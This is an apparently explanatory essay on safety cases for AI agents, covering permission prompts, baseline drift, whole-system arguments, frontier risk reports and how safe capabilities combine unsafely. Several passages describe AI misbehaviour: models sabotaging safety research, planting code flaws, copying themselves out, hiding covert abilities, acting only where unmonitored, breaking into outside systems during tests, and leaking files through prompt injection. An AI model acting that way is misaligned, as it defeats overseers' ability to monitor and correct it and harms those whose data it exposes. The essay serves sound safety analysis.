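If a reviewer's attention is limited, choosing how many actions to refer to them is a safety decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers 500. The second can be less safe because the reviewer has too little attention for each request.

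So the human baseline depends partly on how the developer designs the approvals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. They saw few prompts, each describing the action in plain language. The overreach was also milder, such as buying travel insurance for $12, so the two percentages aren't quite comparable.

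Yan's other results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to improve approvals. In a second group, a model let routine actions run and referred the rest to the user, including all seven overreaching actions. Users blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

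A developer who designs prompts that tire users therefore lowers the standard that the prompts' replacement has to meet. As a safeguard against this, European railway engineers may use an existing system as the reference for a new one only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. A check that misses 86% of clearly dangerous commands would be very unlikely to qualify.

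A stricter test would compare each extension with the best practical alternative. For a coding agent, this might be a well-maintained sandbox or a few clear prompts for the riskiest actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic's August comparisons do not test auto mode against any such arrangement.

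### Drift over several steps

Even if every comparison is sound, risk can build up over many steps. No finite test can prove that two risks are exactly equal, so in practice "no worse" means "not worse by more than a certain margin". If each step adds 10% to the risk and the next comparison uses that higher risk as its baseline, the risk almost doubles in seven steps.

Medical researchers call this biocreep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. As *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* explains, drugs B, C and D may each pass a comparison with the drug before it, even though D is clearly worse than A, the first drug in the series.

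Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how well the usual margins guard against this. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming that 69% of the new treatments were less effective than the standard ones. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were less effective. This figure depends heavily on the 69% assumption, and most of the shortfalls may have been small, but it shows that a generous margin does little to filter out less effective treatments.

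Drift has done harm in American medical device regulation. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the chain behind one surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. The chain went back to 1981 and contained 50 devices in 15 product categories, including an operating table and a balloon syringe. They also recount the case of a metal hip implant that combined three features, each taken from a different device that regulators considered safe. The implant reached the market without clinical testing, and the manufacturer had to recall it because it shed metal particles.

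AI developers have not agreed on a baseline for comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The paper warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise without anyone noticing.

Auto mode's baseline has not clearly drifted so far. Its first comparison was with no checks, and its second was with ordinary human approval, which is slightly more demanding. The baseline would drift if Anthropic next introduced a cheaper classifier and compared it only with the present one, because the present miss rate of 11% would become the standard and human review would drop out of the comparison.

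In medicine, the remedy is to keep the reference fixed. *Efficient Delivery* recommends using the same high-quality comparator for every new drug in a trial network. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against placebo. An AI developer could similarly test each new version against the arrangement that was in place before the first extension, and against reviewers who have time to read. This would limit the drift, but the developer would still have to decide how far from the reference is too far. In a review of 112 studies of safety cases, Lee and colleagues noted that some arguments rely on a comparator without explicitly setting such a threshold.

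### More actions, more exposure

Expected harm depends on how much an agent does as well as on how risky each action is. If severity stays the same:

expected harm = number of actions × risk per action

Suppose an extension halves the risk per action, and users respond by letting the agent take three times as many unattended actions. Expected harm is then 3 × ½ = 1.5 times what it was, even though each action is safer. To keep expected harm the same, the risk per action must fall by the same factor as the number of actions grows.

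Auto mode is partly meant to let agents do more. Anthropic promotes it as a way to leave an agent running for hours on large tasks, and reports that users on its business plans who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If the number of actions grew by 25% too, the risk per action would only need to fall by a fifth to keep the total risk the same. But pull requests are a rough guide to the number of actions, since an agent may take many more actions per pull request when nobody has to approve each action.

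The two August comparisons differ greatly in how much more work agents could do before expected harm rose. In the experiment, the share of dangerous commands that got through fell from 86.4% to 11%, a factor of nearly eight. In the flagged sessions, the share with serious unrequested harm fell by a factor of 2.6. If the amount of work tripled, expected harm would still fall substantially with the first reduction but would rise by about 14% with the second.

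A convincing comparison would report total harm per user per month before and after the change, which accounts for both the risk and the amount of work. Neither figure does this. The experiment assumes that the agent attempts dangerous commands equally often under both arrangements, but people who trust the classifier may give the agent riskier jobs. The production figure counts sessions, so if auto mode sessions are longer, it already includes some of the extra exposure and understates the improvement per action.

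### Users who had already stopped checking

Anthropic's reply to much of this is that many users had already stopped supervising their agents. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all, so auto mode adds a safeguard without necessarily adding much risk. Gusto, a software company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

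This is a strong argument for offering auto mode, but a weaker one for making it the default. Users who have pinned a different default keep it, and others who have set one may be asked once whether they want to switch. The change therefore mostly affects people who never chose a mode and were still receiving prompts. It is also unclear how dangerous the unchecked sessions were. Anthropic has long advised users to switch off the checks only in isolated environments, but it does not report how many followed that advice.

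For people who were still receiving prompts, the case depends on how carefully they read them. Most probably read them carelessly and gain from the change. The minority who read every command may be less safe, even if the average user is safer. They can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The company using the office assistant would have to find out how carefully its own staff read. If they read each message before it goes out, the testers' 13.6% is the wrong baseline, and the company would need to measure its own.

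## The case for arguing about the whole system

Both the modular argument and the comparative argument take most of the system as given. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, objects that many accidents start in the part these arguments leave out.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, distinct from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system made entirely of reliable parts can still kill people, because the parts' specifications can together allow a dangerous state. Nobody can tell whether a valve is safe by examining the valve alone, because its safety depends on what flows through it and what the operators do when it closes.

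### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The craft sent no data on its way down, so investigators had to infer the cause. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in 2000 that the engines had most probably shut down too early:

1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding could make a sensor briefly signal contact.
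2. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It stored that result but could not yet act on it.
3. At 40 metres the software gained permission to act, found the stored touchdown and switched off the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

Leveson uses the case because no part broke. Engineers expected the false signals from the legs, and the software met its requirements. But nobody had told the programmers about the false signals. A system-level requirement prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but it gave no reason, and the programmers' own requirements did not include discarding earlier readings. A test of the unfolding legs might have exposed the problem, but the team had wired the sensors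 wrongly and did not repeat that test after correcting the wiring.

A contract between the legs and the engine software would have exposed the mismatch only if someone had written down that the software relied on the sensors not to signal contact before landing. The programmers had no reason to think of that condition. Leveson would start from the accident instead and ask what could stop the engines while the lander was in the air. That question leads to every source of a false touchdown, whichever team is responsible for it.

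Doshi and colleagues used her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to find the hazards of their calendar agent. Analysts map who or what controls each process. For each command they ask whether harm could follow if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last too long or end too soon. In the office assistant, one such command is the employee's approval of a message:

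- Giving approval is harmful if the message mentions an illness.
- Withholding approval is harmful if the assistant has already moved the meeting, because colleagues will turn up at the old time.
- Late approval may send out a draft that is no longer true.
- A standing approval may outlast the task for which the employee gave it.

Tests of the send function alone would probably find only the first of these. The second arises from the interaction between the calendar and the mail account, and the last concerns the employee's habits.

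### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Leveson is also sceptical of safety cases as such. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents better than other forms of regulation.

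Her main example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who compiled the actual one had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

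The Nimrod's safety case covered the complete aircraft, so widening the claim does not remove this bias. If anything, a hazard whose analysis is unfinished is easier to miss in a longer document. The criticism still applies with some force to small arguments about added capabilities, because the team that built a feature and wants to release it will often write the argument too.

### The BIG argument

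*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) proposes a way to build a safety case for a whole AI system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

"Balanced" means the case weighs physical safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and sets out the trade-offs. "Integrated" means the social, ethical and technical arguments connect, so that a reviewer can trace a promise to the public down to a test of a model and see who is responsible for it. "Grounded" means the case follows established safety practice, describes a particular setting, and requires more evidence where the risk is greater.

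The researchers build the case in layers. The top layer is an ethical argument that the benefits and risks of using the system are distributed acceptably among the people it affects. That argument rests on one about the system in its environment, which rests on arguments about the AI components. For the office assistant, the ethical argument would have to cover the colleagues who receive its messages and the people its files describe. None of them agreed to its use, and a test of the send function has no obvious way to account for them.

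Hawkins also worked on the avionics contracts, so the York researchers evidently do not see the two approaches as rivals. The BIG argument exposes trade-offs but has no rule for settling them. If monitoring every message makes leaks rarer but invades the employee's privacy, the company still has to decide how much loss of privacy to accept for fewer leaks.

### What safety cases for frontier models leave out

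Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), another group at York, apply the same tradition to safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that the AI researchers who write these cases use the name and prestige of safety cases but leave out most of the method.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly that safety cases for frontier models cover too little of a system's life. A traditional safety case begins when design begins and continues until the system is retired. The frontier versions mostly address the decision to release a finished model, and their evidence for its safety is that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but confidence in the engines comes mainly from decisions throughout the design that made failure less likely.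 For a model, the equivalent evidence would include the choice of training data and how the developer changed the training after finding a problem.

They also object to dividing the safety case by stage, as in one proposal for a separate case covering pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. They think this loses the connections between stages, which are the reason for looking at the whole system. For example, if a developer leaves some knowledge of pathogens in the training data, later training and filters have to compensate for it. The argument about any one of these steps can be sound even if the combination leaves a gap.

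Two of their criticisms are about the reasoning. One published template uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why those results are enough. Other templates count only catastrophes as harm, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it reaches that threshold, and who would decide.

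Their alternative starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Their diagram of the argument covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Each requires controls during development, deployment and later use. The diagram is only an illustration, and it doesn't cover harms short of catastrophe.

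The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness. Design decisions are good evidence that an engine is safe because engineers can calculate what a thicker blade will do. AI developers cannot yet calculate how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour, so they have to test the result, and a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of safety than in aviation.

This unpredictability is also one reason Lee and colleagues give for the failure of classical practice on AI systems. That practice assumed three things:

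- *Clear boundaries.* Engineers could list what belonged to the system. With the office assistant, it is unclear whether a web page that can steer it is part of the system or of its surroundings.
- *A stable architecture.* Once approved, a design stayed the same until the next formal change. An agent's behaviour can shift when someone retrains the model, alters the software around it or uses it in a new setting.
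- *Known failure modes.* An analyst could list the ways each part might fail and trace the effects. Developers discover much of what a model does only after training, and Lee and colleagues note that behaviours such as prompt injection came to light only in realistic testing.

They acknowledge that classical safety cases already handled probabilities, human operators and gradual change. Their reasons are a serious problem for an argument that covers one extension and assumes the rest, but also for whole-system arguments, because nobody can be sure that an argument covers the whole system if nobody can say where the system ends.

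### How AI companies argue about a whole model

An early framework for arguments about entire AI systems came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

1. *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
2. *Control*: it might be able to, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
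3. *Trustworthiness*: it could cause one despite those measures, but it would not.
4. *Deference*: AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system safe. The researchers reserved this for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.

The arguments are ordered by increasing model capability. The simplest is that a model is unable to cause harm, but developers can no longer use it once their models improve enough. A company may then have to argue about the model's character, which is much harder to find evidence for.

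Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines several of these types in one argument. A long chapter covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic asks whether a misaligned model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so raise the risk of great harm later. The argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

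A guide to that chapter on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains how the eight claims fit together. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kind it already knows about and the kind it may have missed. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across most situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which only certain situations would trigger. For each kind, roughly:

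expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

A low value for one factor can make up for a high value elsewhere, as the claims show:

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would cause | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
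| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, taking both factors together (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that misalignment deliberately built into a model poses a low risk.

Claim 1 is missing from the table but supports most of it. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to examine and restrain them. A long record without signs of sabotage is good evidence that there has been none if this claim is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false.

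Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims, about earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, the training process and its alignment assessment. It judges that each one alone shows at most that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", but concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Combining moderate evidence in this way is reasonable when the pieces are independent, but the experience with earlier models relies on Claim 1, and the alignment assessment would also lose much of its value if a model could hide what it was doing. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that they recognise when they are being tested.

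### Eight ways to cause harm

Anthropic also identifies eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe and assesses each. The LessWrong guide groups them in pairs, which rely on different arguments about safeguards:

| Pathways | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Making less effort on safety research in general, or sabotaging selected parts of it | General lack of effort is hard to detect, but is unlikely to be catastrophic by itself. Monitoring should reveal repeated sabotage. |
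| Planting hidden flaws in code, or corrupting training data, to help later models | Monitoring should reveal repeated attempts in time to reverse the damage. |
| Copying itself to outside computers, or running unsupervised inside the company | The harm may be irreversible, so safeguards have to stop it early. |
| Undermining work at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments | Outside use is smaller in volume and more cautious than use within Anthropic. |

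The argument for reversible harm inside the company is that a model would probably have to try many times, some of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then repair the damage. If monitors caught 30% of attempts (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if a model needed only one attempt, the chance of catching it would be 30%. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model that learned which places are unmonitored could make all ten there.

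An agent's capabilities therefore affect the argument even though the argument isn't about any single capability. A new tool might let a model act where it isn't monitored, or prevent staff from reversing a mistake they could have reversed before.

Anthropic raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By September it had found four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

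These incidents partly fit Leveson's view. The missing safeguards would have mattered less in a sealed environment, and models are supposed to attack machines in such a test. But some parts did fail, unlike in the Mars lander. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames both the company's operational security and the models, for their motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

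Claim 7, on completeness, is probably the hardest to support. The LessWrong guide finds it unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic thought hard and these were the pathways it found. There is already evidence that such a list can miss a risk. Anthropic's February report did not consider risks from the platforms that contractors use to rate its models' answers. The company later discovered that these contractors had been using the models without bioweapon filters, across 133 million conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk in February as low rather than very low, and thinks other unknown gaps of this sort are more likely than it did before.

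### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has begun to argue about safety before a model is finished, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines dated 28 September 2026, the company proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

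The documentation should cover the model's alignment during training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its actions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a news summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a newly discovered flaw, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

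The dissent report directly addresses the bias Leveson describes, because it gives somebody the job of showing that the system is unsafe. How well it works will depend on how independent its author is, and the author is still an OpenAI employee. The guidelines were only being introduced in September. By November, OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

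### Slow, hard to check and coarse

A whole-system argument takes a long time to redo. Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages and describes its models as they stood on 15 July 2026, before it released its next model, Opus 5. Anthropic could not simply update its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which organised the same chapter around sabotage and a different set of claims. Developers may add several tools to an agent in the six months between such reports. They must either delay those extensions until the next report or decide on them on some other basis.

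Outsiders also struggle to check these arguments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything. The reviewers had much more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

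That disagreement shows that an outsider with access can usefully test such a report, but the public can follow much less of it. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Companies do not have to withhold this much, however. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text.

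The last objection is the most relevant to extending agents. Even a perfect report on a model's catastrophic risk would not settle whether an office assistant may send e-mail, because the harm the company fears is a leaked diagnosis. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in the same month as its risk report, and supported the change with the experiment on permission prompts. If the argument about the model fails, every permission that relies on the model's good behaviour is in doubt, but each permission needs its own evidence even if that argument succeeds.

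### Function-level parts in a whole-system case

Most defenders of the whole-system view accept that a case will contain smaller arguments. Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as combining analysis of the system with analysis of its components. Clymer and colleagues recommend dividing a system into subsystems and assessing the risk of each, then the risk from their interactions, before reaching a conclusion. Kelly starts with separate modules and adds modules for their interactions. The remaining dispute is which argument comes first and whether a sound module is ever enough to approve an extension.

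For the office assistant, the company could start with a safety case for the whole system. It would identify the people who might be harmed, set limits on the harm, and list every route by which information can leave. The argument for the mail gateway would be one module of this case, with the gateway's tests as evidence. The developers of a proposed capability would have to answer questions from the larger case: whether the capability opens another route out, whether anyone monitors that route, and whether staff can reverse a mistake. The company can decide on the evidence for the new capability if the larger argument still holds, but it has to reopen the whole case if the capability opens an unmonitored route.

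Anthropic's missing filters show why a safety argument would need both separate modules and a case for the whole system. A module for the filter would have recorded the condition that every conversation must pass through it. To check that condition, someone would have needed a complete list of the places where people use the model, including the contractors' platforms, and that list belongs in the case for the whole system.

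## Whether capabilities that are safe alone are safe together

Telephone engineers met this problem long before anyone built AI agents. When computers took over telephone exchanges in the 1960s, companies began to offer optional services, called features, such as call forwarding and call waiting. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain in their research review, *Feature interaction*, that developers usually built and tested each feature in isolation. A customer who signed up for two could then find that one stopped the other from working.

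In one example, Alice has a screening service that blocks calls from her phone to Carol's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol whenever his line is busy. If Alice rings Bob while he is talking, the network connects her to Carol. Both services work as designed, since Alice never dialled Carol's number, but the call that screening was supposed to prevent still takes place. If the network doesn't forward the call, Bob's service fails instead.

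The office assistant's mail gateway can fail the same way if a colleague's mailbox automatically forwards everything to a private account. The company's argument covers this case only because someone thought to record it as a dependency.

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as any way one feature modifies or influences another. In one of her examples, Bob writes to Alice under an alias, and a remailing service forwards her replies to his real address. He then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. When Alice next writes to the alias, the remailer forwards her message and the automatic reply goes out from Bob's real address, so she learns who he is.

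Zave, who worked at AT&T, also insists that many interactions are good, and complains that most of the research assumes the opposite. A doctor who calls a patient from home can show the practice's number instead of his own. If the patient calls back, another feature finds the doctor wherever he is. An assistant that writes an e-mail about a file it has read also depends on a good interaction. Engineers therefore have to find the bad interactions while preserving the good ones.

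### Files, web pages and messages

Suppose the office assistant can read private files, open web pages and send messages, and that opening a page cannot itself carry file contents out of the company. Three capabilities can form seven combinations:

| The assistant can use | What could happen to the private files |
|---|---|
| Files | Only the employee sees the answers. |
| Web pages | Planted text may mislead the assistant, but it has no files to give away. |
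| Messages | The assistant knows only what the employee tells it. |
| Files and web pages | Planted text may ask for a file, but the assistant has no way to send it. |
| Web pages and messages | Planted text may cause the assistant to send a message, but without any file contents. |
| Files and messages | The assistant may mention something private by mistake. |
| All three | Planted text may tell the assistant to find a file and send it to someone. |

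An attacker can steal a file only when the assistant has all three capabilities: access to files, access to the web and the ability to send messages. If the company tested messages on an assistant that had no access to files or the web, it would find nothing wrong. Its actual argument for messages included a web page with a hidden request, but only because prompt injection is already a well-known hazard.

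### Closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases in general terms with a directed hypergraph, a diagram in which each point is a capability or outcome. Each arrow runs from one or more input points to one or more output points, and means that an agent with all the inputs can also reach the outputs. In an ordinary diagram of arrows, each arrow starts from a single point.

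Spera illustrates the difference with an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It may book the flight only after it has both worked out the best price and checked the visa requirements. If a designer draws one arrow from "price" to "book flight" and another from "visa" to "book flight", the diagram allows the assistant to book after only one of these steps.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach by combining them. To compute it:

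1. Start with the capabilities the agent has.
2. Find a rule whose inputs are all in the set, and add its outputs.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

The developer also lists the forbidden outcomes. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them.

For the office assistant, two rules are enough to describe the theft of a file:

- Open web pages → receive planted instructions.
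- Read files + send messages + receive planted instructions → leak a file.

If the assistant has only files and messages, neither rule applies, and the closure contains just those two capabilities. If it also gains access to web pages, the first rule adds planted instructions, the second then adds the leak, and the set is unsafe. The calculation is fast even for large systems because its running time grows linearly with the number of capabilities and the total length of the rules.

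### The proof, and when separate arguments suffice

Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe set when someone combines them. An example with three points proves it. Let p and q be capabilities and h a forbidden outcome, and let the only rule be p + q → h. Then:

- The closure of {p} is {p}, because the rule also needs q. So {p} is safe.
- The closure of {q} is {q}, because the rule also needs p. So {q} is safe.
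- The closure of {p, q} is {p, q, h}. So {p, q} is unsafe.

If someone deleted the rule, p and q would be safe together, but each alone would behave exactly as before. So no test of p alone or q alone, however thorough, can distinguish the dangerous case from the harmless one.

The same framework also shows when separate checks are enough. Call an unsafe set minimal if removing any one of its capabilities would make it safe. Taking capabilities away never lets an agent reach more, so every unsafe set contains a minimal one. There are two cases:

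- Every minimal unsafe set has just one member. Then any unsafe agent has at least one capability that is unsafe by itself, and a check of that capability will find the problem.
- Some minimal unsafe set has two or more members. Then each of these passes its own check, but together they reach a forbidden outcome.

If every forbidden outcome were caused by a single capability, developers could safely rely on a separate safety argument for each capability. Every outcome has such a cause when each rule has only one input, because the outcome can be traced back, one input at a time, to a single capability that the agent started with. Some harms from office assistants are roughly like this. An assistant that can delete files can destroy the wrong one without using any other capability, and the argument for deletion can address that. But a leak needs both a source of private information and a way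 to send it out, and these usually come from different capabilities.

The theorem rules out approving each capability in isolation and assuming that they are safe together, but a per-capability argument can also consider the new capability alongside those the agent already has. Suppose an agent has p and the developer wants to add q. If the argument covers q added to the existing system, and the developer knows the rule, the closure of {p, q} shows the problem immediately. Contracts could also expose the problem. The contract for p could record that p is safe as long as the agent lacks q, and adding q would then visibly break that condition. Spera's claim that reasoning with contracts cannot prevent this kind of failure, because neither component violates its contract, is therefore too strong.

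### Which of Spera's results hold

The mathematics behind the theorem is old. Logicians call rules with several conditions and one conclusion Horn clauses, and both this paper and its sequel, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), call the connection "classical". Security researchers also had a similar result by 1988, when Daryl McCullough showed that two systems with a property called non-interference can lose it when connected. In that work the term concerns leaks of secret information, which differs from its meaning in avionics. Spera claims the first formal proof only for combinations of capabilities.

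Theorem 8.4 in the second version of the paper is also wrong. It states that closure gains diminish, meaning that a capability adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller part of that set. The three-point example contradicts this. If an agent has no capabilities, adding q enlarges its closure by one point. If it already has p, adding q enlarges the closure by two, because the agent also reaches h.

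This mistake matters for safety because, if gains did diminish, a developer could add up the effects of separate capabilities and be sure that their joint effect was no larger. That would support arguing for the safety of each capability separately. The paper also relies on the theorem to guarantee that choosing capabilities one at a time, always taking the one with the largest gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, repeats the claim that gains diminish.

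Two more results look unsound:

- Spera states that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. But a developer can decide this by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure without each member in turn. For a set of 20 capabilities, that is 21 quick calculations. The claim could be true only if P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. It can still be hard to list all the minimal unsafe sets, since 20 capabilities may have as many as 184,756 of them.
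- A lemma states that whenever an agent can safely add a new capability, some rule lacks only that capability. In the three-point example, an agent with no capabilities can safely add p, but the only rule lacks both p and q. The proof that the paper's "safe audit surface" covers everything an agent can safely acquire depends on this lemma.

Anyone using these theorems should first check whether a later version corrects them. The central theorem does not depend on any of them, and its proof is short enough to check by hand.

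Spera's model also leaves out conflicts between capabilities, which were part of the problem telephone engineers faced. In the model, an agent never loses a capability once it has reached it, and no capability can block another. But call waiting and call forwarding block each other when a second call arrives on a busy line, because the network must either signal the customer or forward the call. The office assistant would have a similar conflict, which a closure calculation would not find, if one function deleted old messages to protect privacy while another had to keep a record of them.

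*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a conclusion like Spera's with a different model, in which a system is unsafe if any agent in it ever calls a program on a list of dangerous ones. The paper constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every possible input when run alone but unsafe when run together. It also points out that a group of agents is itself a larger agent. Examining the whole group therefore covers interactions that examining each agent separately would miss, but it is as hard as examining one very large agent.

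### What a 21st capability adds

Suppose an agent has 20 capabilities and its developer adds another. The new capability can combine with the old ones in many ways:

| Size of combination | Number that include the new capability |
|---|---|
| Two capabilities | 20 |
| Three capabilities | 190 |
| Four capabilities | 1,140 |
| Any size, including the new capability alone | 1,048,576 |

The last number is 2²⁰ because each of the 20 existing capabilities is either in the combination or not. If a tester spent one minute on each combination, the pairs would take 20 minutes, the triples just over three hours, and all the combinations about two years of nonstop work. Even this testing would not cover everything, because the order of actions and the contents of files and messages also matter.

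A developer who knew all the rules would not need to check these combinations one by one. The agent has all 21 capabilities at once, so a single closure calculation on the full set would be enough, and if the full set is safe, so is every smaller set. The calculation is easy to rerun whenever someone adds a capability. The number of combinations matters because the developer has no complete list of rules, and any of the million combinations could in principle trigger a rule that no one has noticed.

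Most combinations are harmless, because each harm requires particular capabilities. An agent with both a calculator and a calendar can do very little that it couldn't do with just one of them. An attacker who wants a private file needs the agent to have capabilities that read private files, bring in the attacker's text and send information out. Suppose that four of the 20 existing capabilities read private information, three others bring in text from outside, and a new one can send information out. Of the 190 triples that include the new capability, only 4 × 3 = 12 can do all three. If the new capability only does arithmetic, none of them can.

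Telephone engineers narrowed the possibilities in a similar way. Calder and colleagues report that there were too many possible interactions for manual inspection or simple testing. Many researchers recommended a filter that quickly discards unlikely combinations, followed by a slow and demanding analysis of the rest. Calder and colleagues found wide acceptance that automated methods could guide a thorough analysis by people but not replace it. They also found few studies on an industrial scale, so it is unclear how much the filters missed.

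Hazard analysis can help identify which combinations a filter should select for examination. Engineers who start from the features have no particular reason to examine automatic replies together with a remailer. But if they start from the harm and ask what could reveal Bob's real address, they will look at everything that sends mail from that address, including the automatic replies. Leveson's method starts from harms in this way, but it cannot find the combinations behind a harm that nobody listed.

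### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that use several tools, from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more other capabilities to be present together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

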